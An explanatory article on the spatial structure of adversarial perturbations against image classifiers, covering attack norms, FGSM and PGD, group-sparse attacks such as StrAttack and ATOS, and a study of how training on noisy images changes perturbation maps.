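# How the spatial structure of adversarial perturbations reveals where image classifiers are fragile

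## What is an adversarial perturbation, and what can be seen in a picture of one?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to make a classifier give a wrong answer. The classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that sorts images into a fixed list of classes such as "banana" or "ambulance". The altered image, called an adversarial example, usually looks the same as the original to a person. A perturbation has a value for every pixel, so it can itself be displayed as an image. Its spatial pattern varies with the attack, the network and how the network was trained.

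Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first reported the effect in deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took an image that the network classified correctly, picked a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change that would produce that label while keeping every pixel within its normal range. Finding the exact minimum is too hard for a deep network, so they used a numerical optimiser to approximate it. They made AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet photograph-recognition contest, label randomly chosen photographs "ostrich" with an average change of about 0.0065 per pixel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

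Random noise does far less harm than an adversarial perturbation. Szegedy and colleagues added Gaussian noise (an independent random value for each pixel, drawn from a bell curve) to small images of handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, and about half were still labelled correctly. With adversarial perturbations about a sixteenth as strong, none were. The direction of a perturbation therefore matters much more than its size, and a picture of the perturbation shows that direction.

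More than a decade later, machine-learning systems are still vulnerable to attack, according to NIST, the US standards agency. Its *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) covers the most widely studied attacks, including evasion, the family that adversarial perturbations belong to.

### The classifier as a function of pixels

A grey image with 60 rows and 60 columns is a list of 3,600 numbers between 0 and 1; a colour image has three numbers per pixel. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write the classifier as a function of this list. The network's layers turn the pixel values into one score per class. The last step, the softmax, rescales these scores into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, and the classifier picks the class with the largest number.

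Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, treat every possible image as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel. The classifier divides this space into regions, such as one for "banana" and one for "mushroom", and the surface where two regions meet is the decision boundary. An adversarial perturbation is a short step across this boundary into the wrong region. Tabacof and Valle had to add noise considerably stronger than the original perturbation before their adversarial images left the wrong region completely, which suggests that the region is not tiny.

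To find the step, an attacker needs to know the direction of the boundary, and the input gradient gives a local estimate. Training uses a loss, a number that grows as the probability of the correct class falls. The input gradient is the derivative of this loss, or of a class score, with respect to each pixel. It measures how fast the loss or score rises as that pixel gets brighter. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all 3,600 values in one backward pass through the network.

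The gradient can also be drawn directly. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) took the derivative of a class score with respect to each pixel, dropped the sign, and for colour images kept the largest of the three channel values. The resulting saliency map shows how strongly each pixel influences the classifier's output. It uses the same kind of derivative as a gradient-based attack, but involves no attack.

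### How an attack computes the change

An attack needs a limit on the size of the change, and the attack norm measures that size. The L0 norm counts the pixels that change. The L1 norm adds up the absolute changes. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is ordinary distance in pixel space. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel.

The norms can disagree sharply. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, worked with grey images of 60 by 60 pixels, each showing a single curve, and trained networks to decide whether the curve crosses itself. They found perturbations with an L2 size below 0.15 very hard to spot, and those above 0.30 rather obvious. Here are two ways to spend an L2 budget of 0.15 on such an image:

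| Norm | One pixel changes by 0.15 | All 3,600 pixels change by 0.0025 |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 1 | 3,600 |
| L1 | 0.15 | 9 |
| L2 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| L∞ | 0.15 | 0.0025 |

Carlini and Wagner caution that no norm perfectly measures how similar two images look to people. The choice of norm also affects the perturbation's pattern, whatever the classifier.

The simplest attack takes one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it as the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

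x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here x is the clean image, y its correct label, L the loss, ∇ₓL the input gradient and ε the L∞ limit. The attack computes the gradient once, then brightens or darkens each pixel by ε, depending only on the gradient's sign at that pixel. In their best-known demonstration, Goodfellow and colleagues changed the prediction of GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, with an ε of 0.007, which matched the smallest brightness step an 8-bit image file can store.

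Goodfellow and colleagues used simple arithmetic to explain why such small changes are enough. Suppose a class score is a weighted sum of the n pixels, and the weights have an average magnitude m. If every pixel moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the score rises by ε · m · n. For the image in the right-hand column of the table, that is 0.0025 × 3,600 × m, or 9m, as much as nine typical pixels could contribute by going from black to white. Each change is invisible, but they all push the score the same way, whereas random changes would mostly cancel. Deep networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen, and the success of such a crude attack is decent evidence for that.

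FGSM uses the gradient at the starting image only, and the gradient changes as the image moves. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore repeated the step many times at a small size and, after each step, clipped every pixel back to within ε of its original value. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated this procedure as projected gradient descent, or PGD, and started it from random points near the clean image:

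xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) )

At each round, the attack computes the gradient at the current image xₜ, takes a step of size α, and applies the projection Π, which moves the result to the nearest allowed image if the step went too far. Under an L∞ limit, the projection is Kurakin's clipping. Under an L2 limit, the attack usually steps along the gradient itself instead of its sign, and the projection shrinks an oversized perturbation uniformly until its L2 size is ε. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer lowers the loss for that class instead of raising the loss for the correct one.

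Repeating the attack step changes what the perturbation looks like. On the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, Kurakin and colleagues found that the one-step attack in effect adds noise of strength ε to the image, which destroys its content when ε is large, while the repeated attacks use much finer perturbations. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on digits and small photographs from up to 100,000 random starting points per image. The final losses were nearly equal, but the solutions were far apart, at angles close to 90 degrees to one another. Any single perturbation is therefore one of many that would have worked about as well, and a feature that recurs across many runs is more trustworthy than one seen in a single picture.

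### Three ways to train, and the data manifold

Standard training uses clean images, without added noise or adversarial perturbations. Noise training adds random Gaussian noise to the pixels of the training images. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) varied the strength of the noise randomly from one iteration to the next, up to a fixed maximum. Kindermans and Staats trained with noise that had a standard deviation of 0.08.

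Adversarial training generates new perturbations of the training images at each step and trains the network on the perturbed images. Mądry and colleagues formulate this as choosing the weights that minimise the average loss when each image carries the allowed perturbation that maximises its loss. FGSM had already made adversarial training fast enough to be practical, and Goodfellow and colleagues used it to cut a digit classifier's error on attacked images from 89.4% to 17.9%. When they trained with random changes of the same size at each pixel as a control, the error was still 86.2%. Kindermans and Staats later obtained a far larger benefit from noise, with different data and a different attack, so the 2014 control does not establish how much noise training can help in general.

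The data manifold is the set of images that the process behind the data can produce, and a change that takes an image out of this set is off-manifold. For photographs, nobody can say exactly where the set ends, because lenses and file compression also add blemishes. Kindermans and Staats built their curve images to avoid this problem. Their program draws each curve from a list of parameters and computes a brightness of exactly zero at more than about ten pixels from the curve, so a faint texture in an empty corner of such an image is definitely off-manifold.

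With real data, researchers have to approximate the manifold. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) estimates it with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images into a few numbers and rebuilds them, and then splits each perturbation into a part along the manifold and a part off it. For a handwritten 8 that the attack pushed towards a 2, the small part along the manifold darkened the strokes that close the two loops, as a person might. The larger part, off the manifold, was hard to interpret.

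### Drawing the perturbation

A perturbation map is the adversarial perturbation, rescaled and drawn as a picture. Subtracting the clean image from the attacked image, pixel by pixel, gives differences that are positive where the attack brightened the image and negative where it darkened it. These differences are multiplied by some factor and added to a middle grey, so that unchanged pixels appear grey, brightened pixels lighter and darkened pixels darker. Szegedy and colleagues multiplied the differences by ten, added 128 on the usual 0 to 255 scale, and cut off any values outside that range.

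It is easy to forget that the map is magnified. An L2 size of 0.15 on a 60 by 60 image corresponds to a root-mean-square change of 0.15 / √3,600 = 0.0025 per pixel. That is about 0.64 on the 0-to-255 brightness scale, less than one step, so much of the perturbation would be lost to rounding if the attacked image were saved as an ordinary file. If the largest change anywhere is 0.01 and the software stretches the map until this value reaches pure black or white, the magnification factor is 50, and a typical pixel in the map differs from the grey background by about 32 steps. The result is a bold pattern that would look exactly the same if the perturbation were ten times weaker or stronger. Readers can compare the strength of two perturbations from their maps only if both maps use the same factor.

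Some authors draw the absolute value of the change instead, as Szegedy and colleagues did for a second network. This removes the direction of each change and can also hide the spatial pattern. For example, a checkerboard that alternates between +0.002 and −0.002 has the same absolute value everywhere, so it appears as a uniform grey. Saliency maps of the kind Simonyan and colleagues introduced also drop the sign and can hide an alternating pattern in the same way.

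### What to look for

Many perturbation maps have no recognizable form. Tabacof and Valle saw no obvious form in theirs, except that the maps for handwritten digits faintly suggested erasing and rewriting. Goodfellow and colleagues drew the most damaging L∞ perturbation for a simple classifier that tells 3s from 7s, and found that a person would not readily connect it with either digit. The classifier's weights determined that perturbation exactly, so a map without visible form need not be random, and knowing what to measure helps in finding its structure.

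One property of a perturbation is how its energy is distributed across the image. The energy is the sum of the squared pixel changes, which is the square of the L2 size, so a perturbation of size 0.15 has an energy of 0.0225. If the change were even, a patch of 10 by 10 pixels would hold 100/3,600 of the energy, just under 3%, so a much larger share means that the attack concentrates there. These shares are hard to judge by eye. For example, a perturbation could combine a checkerboard of strength 0.002 over the whole frame with a blob of root-mean-square strength 0.009 in one such patch. The checkerboard would hold 0.0144 of the 0.0225, nearly two thirds, even though the blob would stand out more in the picture.

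Another is the mix of spatial frequencies, or how rapidly brightness varies across the map. Broad shading is low frequency and fine detail is high. Any image is a sum of striped patterns, each a smooth wave with its own spacing and orientation, and the two-dimensional Fourier spectrum shows how strong each pattern is. Yin and colleagues plot it in the usual way, with the broadest stripes at the centre and finer ones towards the edges. When they averaged the spectra of small photographs, the strength was concentrated near the centre, whereas Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies. They also showed that a network can correctly classify half of its ImageNet test photographs from high-frequency detail so faint that they had to rescale it before people could see it.

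The last thing to look for is regular repetition. The finest stripes that a 60-pixel row can hold alternate at every pixel, making 30 cycles. A pixel-by-pixel checkerboard reaches that limit both horizontally and vertically, so it has the highest frequency the image can contain, and its spectrum is a single bright point in the corner. A checkerboard of 2-by-2-pixel blocks gives four points instead, each halfway between the centre and a corner. Fine but irregular grain spreads over the outer spectrum as a haze without such peaks. The spectrum is worth checking because a computer screen can create or remove a checkerboard. If the software shrinks the map by averaging neighbouring pixels, the pattern turns plain grey, and if it skips pixels, aliasing can make fine detail look coarse.

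A spectrum drawn this way doesn't show where in the image the perturbation is. A weak checkerboard over the whole image and a strong one in a single patch both put their energy at or near the same corner, so the map and its spectrum have to be read together. The same transform can be applied to the input gradient, without an attack. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, used it to measure which frequencies a network responds to, and found consistent preferences that depended on the dataset, training method and architecture.

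## How does the attack norm shape the pattern?

Part of the pattern in a perturbation map comes from the attacker's choice of norm. Two attackers who start from the same image, network and input gradient can produce very different maps if they use different norms. For very small perturbations, a short calculation gives the norm's contribution exactly.

### The best small step under each norm

Write g for the input gradient and δ for the perturbation. Close to the clean image, the loss changes almost like a weighted sum of the pixel changes:

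L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g · δ

The product g · δ multiplies each pixel's change by its gradient and adds up the results. The attacker wants to make this sum as large as possible, using a perturbation whose norm is at most ε. Hölder's inequality, a standard bound on such sums, gives the maximum:

largest gain = ε · ‖g‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

Here p is the order of the attack norm, and ‖g‖_q is the size of the gradient in the dual norm. L1 and L∞ are duals of each other, and L2 is its own dual. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018), Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues used this result to tie a network's vulnerability to the size of its gradients. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves the result in the same way, with the FGSM direction as the L∞ case.

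The best perturbation takes a different shape under each norm. Under L∞, each pixel can change by up to ε independently of the others, so the attacker moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction of its gradient's sign, δ = ε · sign(g). Pixels with a gradient of exactly zero have no effect and stay unchanged. Under L2, the pixels share a limit on the sum of their squared changes, and doubling a pixel's change uses four times as much of that limit. The attacker therefore does best by spreading the change over many pixels in proportion to their gradients: δ = ε · g/‖g‖₂. Under L1, a unit of change uses the same amount of the limit at any pixel, so the attacker puts the entire change into the pixel with the largest gradient.

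Take an image of four pixels with the gradient g = (8, −4, 1, 0), and a budget of 1:

| Attack norm | Best perturbation | Gain in loss | Share of the energy on each pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | (1, −1, 1, 0) | 8 + 4 + 1 = 13 | 33%, 33%, 33%, 0% |
| L2 | g/9 = (8/9, −4/9, 1/9, 0) | (64 + 16 + 1)/9 = 9 | 79%, 20%, 1%, 0% |
| L1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 8 | 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% |

The third pixel has an eighth of the first pixel's gradient. The L∞ attack changes it as much as the first, the L2 attack changes it an eighth as much, and the L1 attack does not change it.

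A budget of 1 allows a different amount of change under each norm, so the gains in the table don't show which norm is the most dangerous. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest scaling the budget with the number of pixels d, as ε_p = ε_∞ · d^(1/p). The right-hand column of the earlier table of norms follows this rule. For the four pixels, the budgets become 1, 2 and 4 and the gains become 13, 18 and 32, which reverses the order of the norms.

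There is also a formula for the norms in between. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) derives one for the best perturbation under any Lp limit, and its one-step version is:

δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ) · (|gᵢ| / ‖g‖_q)^(q−1)

The exponent q − 1 controls how much the size of the change varies between pixels. For the L2 norm it is 1, so each pixel changes in proportion to its gradient. For the L4 norm it is 1/3, so a pixel with an eighth of another's gradient receives half as much change. As p grows, the exponent falls towards 0 and the changes become equal in size. The exponent grows without limit as p falls towards 1, which concentrates the perturbation on the pixel with the largest gradient.

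All this holds for small steps. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) shows that the L∞ and L2 solutions fall short of the optimum by an error of order ε². Halving ε therefore halves the gain but cuts the error to about a quarter. Experiments by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggested that the first-order term dominates in practice.

Pixel values are also limited to the range from 0 (black) to 1 (white), so each pixel can change by at most 1. An L1 budget of 9 must therefore be spread over at least nine pixels, and the map shows scattered strong dots. An L0 attack with a cap on each pixel's change looks similar, because the best first-order attack moves the k pixels with the largest gradients by the full cap. In the example, changing two pixels with a cap of 1 gives the perturbation (1, −1, 0, 0) and a gain of 12.

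### What a one-step L∞ map hides

An FGSM map contains at most three shades: light, dark, and the middle grey of pixels with no gradient. If the gradient is nonzero everywhere and no pixel is clipped at black or white, patches of the same size have equal perturbation energy, whether they cover the object or an empty corner. An FGSM perturbation that fills the frame is therefore not evidence that the network relies on the background. The signs still show, for example, whether neighbouring pixels alternate, but a gradient texture a thousand times weaker than the signal on the object appears at the same contrast.

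Suppose that 100 pixels on the object have a gradient of magnitude 20, and the 3,500 background pixels have a gradient of magnitude 1. The L∞ map puts 97% of its energy in the background, while the L2 map puts 8% there. Each map is the correct solution to its own optimisation problem. In the L∞ attack, the background contributes 3,500ε of the total gain of 5,500ε, through the build-up of small changes that Goodfellow and colleagues described. However, the L∞ map does not show how little each background pixel matters individually.

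Under an L∞ limit, attacks with many steps perturb pixels less uniformly than single-step attacks do. PGD still uses only the gradient's signs, but these can change from one step to the next. Suppose ε is 0.01 and each step is 0.002. A pixel whose gradient keeps its sign reaches the limit after five steps and stays there, while a pixel whose sign flips at every step ends up about where it started. Pixels between these extremes change by intermediate amounts, which appear as shades of grey on the map.

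Those shades measure how steady a pixel's gradient was, but they give little information about its size. A pixel with a tiny gradient still changes by the full ε if the gradient never changes sign. Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* that the repeated sign attack, like FGSM, discards the size of each pixel's gradient and gives all pixels the same step size. In their ImageNet tests, with the total perturbation held equal, the repeated sign attack needed more iterations to produce adversarial examples than the other attacks they compared. An L2 attack, which Kindermans and Staats used on their drawn curves, preserves the relative sizes of the gradients.

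The same duality affects training. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues showed that, to first order, adding FGSM examples to the training set amounts to penalizing the L1 norm of the input gradient. The norm used in adversarial training can therefore also alter the network's saliency maps.

### Different algorithms on the same network

The attacker's choice of loss also matters, because it determines which class scores the perturbation acts on. Ozbulak and colleagues analysed this for attacks that aim at a chosen target class. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is minus the logarithm of a class's probability. While the network is still confident in the original class, the gradient of this loss is approximately the difference between the gradients of the original class's score and the target's score. The perturbation then erases evidence for the original class while adding evidence for the target.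 An attack that only raises the target's score lacks the erasing component.

The two losses also differ late in the attack. Once the network gives the target class a high probability, the cross-entropy gradient approaches zero. A sign attack can keep taking full-sized steps until the gradient is too small for the computer to represent. An attack on the scores themselves doesn't have this limit and can keep strengthening its pattern.

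*Perturbation Analysis of Adversarial Attacks in the Spatial Domain*, a poster by Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve, compared four attacks on ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier with 50 layers: plain gradient ascent on the target's score, the optimiser-based attack of Szegedy and colleagues, the repeated sign attack, and Carlini and Wagner's attack. Each left its own characteristic pattern, although none of them specifies where to change the image.

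The evidence for the patterns themselves is visual. The poster's transfer tests, which count how often a perturbation made for one network also fools another, give stronger evidence that the attacks differ. Perturbations from Carlini and Wagner's attack fooled AlexNet 51% of the time, compared with 32% to 36% for the other three attacks, although the average amount of perturbation was nearly the same for all four (5.7% to 6.2%). On the deeper ResNet-152, the rates were 25% for Carlini and Wagner's attack and 9% to 13% for the others. Ozbulak and colleagues also reported that perturbations transferred more often when they were concentrated on the main object. If so, the choice of attack affects both where a map is bright and how far the map applies to other networks.

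### Attacks that favour connected pixels

None of the four norms depends on which pixels are neighbours, so shuffling the pixels of a perturbation leaves every norm unchanged. Some later attacks also favour changing pixels in connected groups, partly to make the maps easier to interpret.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Structured Adversarial Attack*, introduced such an attack under the name StrAttack. They divide the image into square blocks, or groups, and search for the perturbation that minimises

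f(x + δ) + γ‖δ‖₂² + τ Σ_G ‖δ_G‖₂

while no pixel changes by more than ε. The first term is Carlini and Wagner's loss, which falls as the target class overtakes the others. The second is the energy. The third adds up the L2 sizes of the perturbation within each block G, and the weight τ sets its importance.

This last term is smaller when the perturbation is concentrated in fewer blocks. On a 299 by 299 image, blocks of 13 by 13 pixels form a 23 by 23 grid, or 529 in total. A perturbation spread evenly over all of them has a group penalty √529 = 23 times as large as one with the same energy in a single block. In each round, the solver sets the perturbation to zero in any block where its L2 size falls below a threshold, and shrinks it in the rest.

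Xu and colleagues compared StrAttack with Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, using random target classes. Both attacks always succeeded. On CIFAR-10, whose photographs are 32 by 32 pixels, StrAttack changed an average of 487 colour values per image, while the L2 attack changed 2,956. The L2 size of the perturbations was almost the same. On ImageNet, StrAttack changed about 52,000 values and the L2 attack about 263,000, but StrAttack's perturbations were 56% larger in L2 size and their largest single change was two and a half times as large. The claim that StrAttack concentrates the perturbation without extra distortion therefore holds only for the small photographs.

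StrAttack's perturbations also overlapped more with the regions that class activation maps highlight. These are coarse maps, computed from a network's late layers, of where the evidence for a class lies. To turn a goose into a "sorrel", a kind of horse, StrAttack mainly changed the goose's head. Xu and colleagues measured the overlap by marking the most important region in each map and dividing the perturbation's L2 size inside that region by its total L2 size. Over 500 ImageNet examples, the ratio averaged 0.77 for StrAttack and 0.65 for Carlini and Wagner's attack. Squaring these figures gives a rough share of the perturbation's energy, or squared L2 size, inside the region. The difference is moderate, at 59% for StrAttack and 42% for Carlini and Wagner's attack, which does not favor grouped changes.

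In another test, they removed the weakest changes from Carlini and Wagner's perturbations until as few pixels remained as in StrAttack's. Only 6.7% of the images still fooled the network, so the attack had depended on the faint, scattered changes. This is not very surprising, because Carlini and Wagner's attack searches for the smallest perturbation that succeeds. The resulting image is just past the decision boundary, where removing almost any part of the perturbation can undo the attack.

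Zhu, Chen and Wang (2021) compared the two kinds of sparsity within one method in *Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm*. Their homotopy attack penalizes the number of changed values, starting with a heavy penalty and lowering it in stages until the attack succeeds. No value may change by more than 0.05. A second version penalizes the number of changed groups of values instead. On ImageNet, the first version changed an average of about 2,700 values, roughly 1% of the total. The second changed an average of about 7,700, all within fewer than nine of 423 groups.

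The pixel-sparse version sometimes changed pixels outside the object. With the group penalty, the changes covered the object's most informative areas in five of the six examples shown. For the sixth, a killer whale, Zhu and colleagues suggested that the classifier had learned from its training photographs to associate the whale with its trainer, and the class activation map supported this. Their explanation for the general difference is that single pixels outside the object can have the largest effect, whereas a group attack picks the groups with the largest total effect. This explanation is convincing, although six examples are few.

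A four-pixel example shows how the attack norm can change where a network appears vulnerable. The first two pixels are in the background, the last two are on the object, and the gradient is (8, 0, 5, −5). If an attack may change one pixel by 1, the largest gain is 8, from changing the first background pixel. If it may change both pixels in one of these pairs by 1 each, the largest gain is 10, from changing the object pair. The network is the same in both cases, and the apparently vulnerable location moves because the second attack sums gradient magnitudes over pairs.

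### Does the group penalty find a region or impose one?

The most recent of these attacks makes the strongest claim. In October 2025, Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, presented ATOS (Attack Through Overlapping Sparsity). They write that its group version highlights the regions that are critical from the network's perspective. Its penalty is a smooth count of the windows that contain any change:

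r(δ) = Σ_b [1 − exp(−‖δ_b‖₂² / 2σ²)]

δ_b is the part of the perturbation inside window b. When σ is large, the penalty behaves like energy and allows a diffuse perturbation. The attack then reduces σ in stages, and each window's term approaches 1 if the window contains any change and 0 if it doesn't. An additional term can limit the largest pixel changes.

The windows overlap, so the method needs no fixed grid, but their size is preset. On ImageNet they measure 16 by 16 pixels and are spaced 2 pixels apart. Heshmati and colleagues chose these values based on coverage and the amount of computation required. A pixel away from the edge lies in 64 windows. A hundred such pixels, scattered too far apart to share any windows, would touch 6,400, while a 10 by 10 block aligned with the spacing touches 144. Because the penalty is so much smaller for the block, ATOS will produce compact patches on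 almost any network.

ATOS also has a version that counts changed pixels and ignores their neighbours, which provides a direct test. If connected regions were what it takes to fool the network, the freedom to scatter changes would save the attacker little. These are the average numbers of changed pixels, without the term that limits their strength:

| Classifier | Aim of the attack | Free to scatter | With group penalty |
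|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, CIFAR-10 | Any wrong class | 6 | 15 |
| Small network, CIFAR-10 | Least likely class | 16 | 52 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | Any wrong class | 98 | 666 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | Least likely class | 396 | 1,957 |
| ViT-S/16, ImageNet | Any wrong class | 211 | 860 |
| ViT-S/16, ImageNet | Least likely class | 501 | 2,644 |

Both versions of the attack succeeded on every image, but the version with the group penalty changed between two and a half and seven times as many pixels. Neither version is certain to find the true minimum, so the ratios are approximate, though the penalty increased the number of changed pixels in every row. The connected shape comes from the penalty, and these networks can be fooled by perturbations that lack that shape.

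Away from the image's edges, the penalty is the same wherever a patch lies, so the patch's location depends on the network and the image. A group-sparse map is thus fair evidence that the gradient, summed over patches of the chosen size, is strong in that part of the image. It is poor evidence about the outline of a weak spot, and it can miss a single influential pixel. The penalty's exact form also matters. On ResNet-152, with changes kept faint, StrAttack and ATOS both fooled the network every time, but StrAttack altered 9,324 pixels per image and ATOS 1,342, so their maps can't both show the borders of the vulnerable region.

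Heshmati and colleagues support their claim with an interpretability score, on which ATOS beat StrAttack. The score measures how much of the perturbation falls on pixels that stand out in an adversarial saliency map, which marks where a change would raise the target class's score and lower the original's. The map is computed from the network's gradients, and the attack follows gradients of the same class scores, so a good match between the map and the perturbation is close to guaranteed. Xu and colleagues measured overlap with class activation maps, which is a somewhat more independent test, though those maps also come from the network under attack.

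ViT-S/16 is a vision transformer, a type of network that cuts the image into square patches before processing it. In an example from Heshmati and colleagues, even the perturbations made without a group penalty followed the layout of these patches. Nothing in the attack favored that layout, so it must reflect the network.

Perturbations also differ between networks under the same kind of attack. On ordinary classifiers, the ATOS perturbations lay only partly on the object. On two classifiers built to resist attacks, the group version of ATOS produced visible changes that resembled the target class, and when the target was "snail", the resulting pattern differed between the two. Heshmati and colleagues had to relax the limits on the perturbation for these classifiers, and they show only two photographs, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, the attack's preference for groups was the same for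 both classifiers, so it can't explain why the snail patterns differ.

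## What changes in the pattern when a classifier is trained on noisy images?

If the same attack produces different perturbation maps on two networks, the difference can be attributed to the networks. In 2022, Kindermans and Staats trained a ResNet-34, an image classifier with 34 layers, once on clean drawings and once on drawings with added Gaussian noise. They then attacked both versions using L2 PGD with perturbations of the same size. On the version trained on clean drawings, the perturbations formed a widespread checkerboard and were also concentrated on meaningful parts of the drawing. On the version trained with noise, the checkerboard was gone, but the perturbations were still concentrated on those parts.

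### Drawings with a known answer

Photographs are poor material for this experiment because their correct labels can be a matter of opinion. One ImageNet photograph, for example, prominently shows both a dog and a pile of cherries. Kindermans and Staats's Squiggles are computer-drawn curves, and a program can check whether each one crosses itself.

A drawing starts as a list of parameters, and the space of all such lists is the latent space. In the main version of the data, called SineNet, 1,200 parameters set the heights, frequencies and phases of 300 waves, which add up to a curve. The program computes 100 points along this curve and centres them in the frame. It then gives each pixel a brightness of roughly exp(−r²), where r is the distance in pixels to the nearest point. The brightness is 1 at a point, 0.37 one pixel away and about 0.0001 three pixels away. To find the label, the program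 joins the points with straight segments and checks whether any segments cross. About 65% of the SineNet curves do not cross themselves.

Most research on attacks assumes that a small change doesn't change the true label. With Squiggles, the program can recompute the label after any change to the curve's parameters. Every drawing it can produce is on the data manifold by definition. All the steps except the labelling are differentiable, so an attacker can backpropagate through the classifier and the drawing program to change the curve's parameters instead of the image's pixels.

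The same method can measure how hard a drawing is. Kindermans and Staats pushed the parameters towards the opposite class at nine sizes, from 0.01875 to 4.8, and recomputed the true label each time. They used the smallest size that flipped the label as an estimate of the distance to the true decision boundary, where a curve is about to gain or lose a crossing. The estimate is an upper bound, because a better search might find a smaller change that flips the label. To guide the search, they used the gradient of a network trained on a second family of curves, so that the mistakes of the network under study would not distort the measurement.

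They trained the ResNet-34 on 66,355,200 drawings without repeating any, about 55 times the number of images in ImageNet's training set. It was 98.75% accurate on 98,304 new drawings. Accuracy fell to 97.95% when they trained on about 2 million drawings, and to 89.35% with about 33,000, repeated many times. A shortage of training examples is therefore unlikely to explain what happened under attack.

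### Attacks on the pixels and attacks on the curve

These are the main results at 60 by 60 pixels:

| Training images | What the attack changes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Nothing | 98.75% |
| Clean | Pixels, L2 size 0.15 | 12.86% |
| Clean | Curve parameters, most effective size | 94.8% |
| Noisy, σ = 0.08 | Pixels, L2 size 0.15 | 92.84% |

A pixel attack that people can hardly see destroys the classifier's accuracy, while the most effective attack on the curve's parameters lowers it by about four percentage points. The parameter attack can only produce drawings that the program could have made, so it never leaves the manifold. Kindermans and Staats concluded that nearly all the successful pixel attacks leave it.

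The sizes of the two attacks are not comparable, because one is a distance between images and the other a distance between lists of parameters. Kindermans and Staats therefore tried all nine latent sizes and reported the worst result, which came at a size of 0.075. Larger steps caused fewer errors. They often changed the true label as well, and a curve that has moved far enough can become easier to classify. PGD may search a space of 1,200 interacting parameters badly, so a stronger search might find more errors on the manifold.

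Training on noisy images is another way to test whether attacks succeed by leaving the manifold. If they do, a larger manifold should stop them, and Kindermans and Staats describe the added noise as inflating the manifold like a balloon around the clean drawings. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 on 3,600 pixels has an expected L2 size of 0.08 × √3,600 = 4.8, which is 32 times the size of the attack, so the attacked drawings fall well inside the inflated region.

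With noise training, the error rate under attack fell from 87.14% to 7.16%. On this basis, Kindermans and Staats attribute 92% of the successful attacks to leaving the manifold. That percentage assumes that noise training only enlarges the manifold. If it also makes the network less sensitive to pixel changes in general, part of the improvement comes from that instead, and the error rates in the table don't distinguish the two effects.

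Training on noisy images also protected the network only partially. PGD perturbations were still much more effective against it than random noise of the same size, so the network remained far more vulnerable in some directions than in others. The perturbation maps show these directions.

### Excusable errors

Training on noisy images also changed which drawings the attack could make the classifier get wrong. Kindermans and Staats consider an error excusable if the drawing is objectively difficult, meaning that it lies close to the true decision boundary and a person would also find it hard. An error on a curve whose two strands almost touch is therefore excusable, but mistaking a big loop with an obvious crossing for a curve without one is not.

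By this standard, most of the classifier's ordinary mistakes were excusable. Of the misclassified drawings, 53% were within 0.01875 of the true boundary, the smallest distance measured, compared with 6% of all drawings. Errors from the latent-space attack were closer to the boundary than typical drawings but farther from it than ordinary mistakes.

Pixel attacks on the network with standard training behaved differently. The drawings they spoiled lay at the same distances from the boundary as drawings in general, so easy curves were spoiled as often as hard ones. This had to happen because the attacks spoiled 87% of all drawings, and only a few drawings lie near the boundary.

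The result for the noise-trained network is more informative, because the 7% of drawings it got wrong under attack could have been at any distance from the boundary. They were strongly concentrated near it, at distances similar to those of ordinary mistakes. Kindermans and Staats also looked at examples and found the crossings less obvious than in the drawings that fooled the other network. A few drawings far from the boundary still fooled the noise-trained network, which they accept could count as truly adversarial.

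### What the maps show

Kindermans and Staats showed each original drawing next to its attacked version and the perturbation map. According to the caption, the perturbations for the network with standard training focus on meaningful regions but also contain a widespread checkerboard. This texture extends into empty parts of the frame, where it must be off-manifold. The noise-trained network's perturbations lack the widespread checkerboard, also according to the caption.

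In the paper's main text, Kindermans and Staats write that the perturbation for the noise-trained network is highly focused on a meaningful region, "which was not the case for traditional adversarial examples." The main text and captions agree about the checkerboard but differ slightly on whether the focus was already there before noise training or became distinct only afterwards. The caption describes the maps in more detail, and according to it, noise training removed the checkerboard and left the focus.

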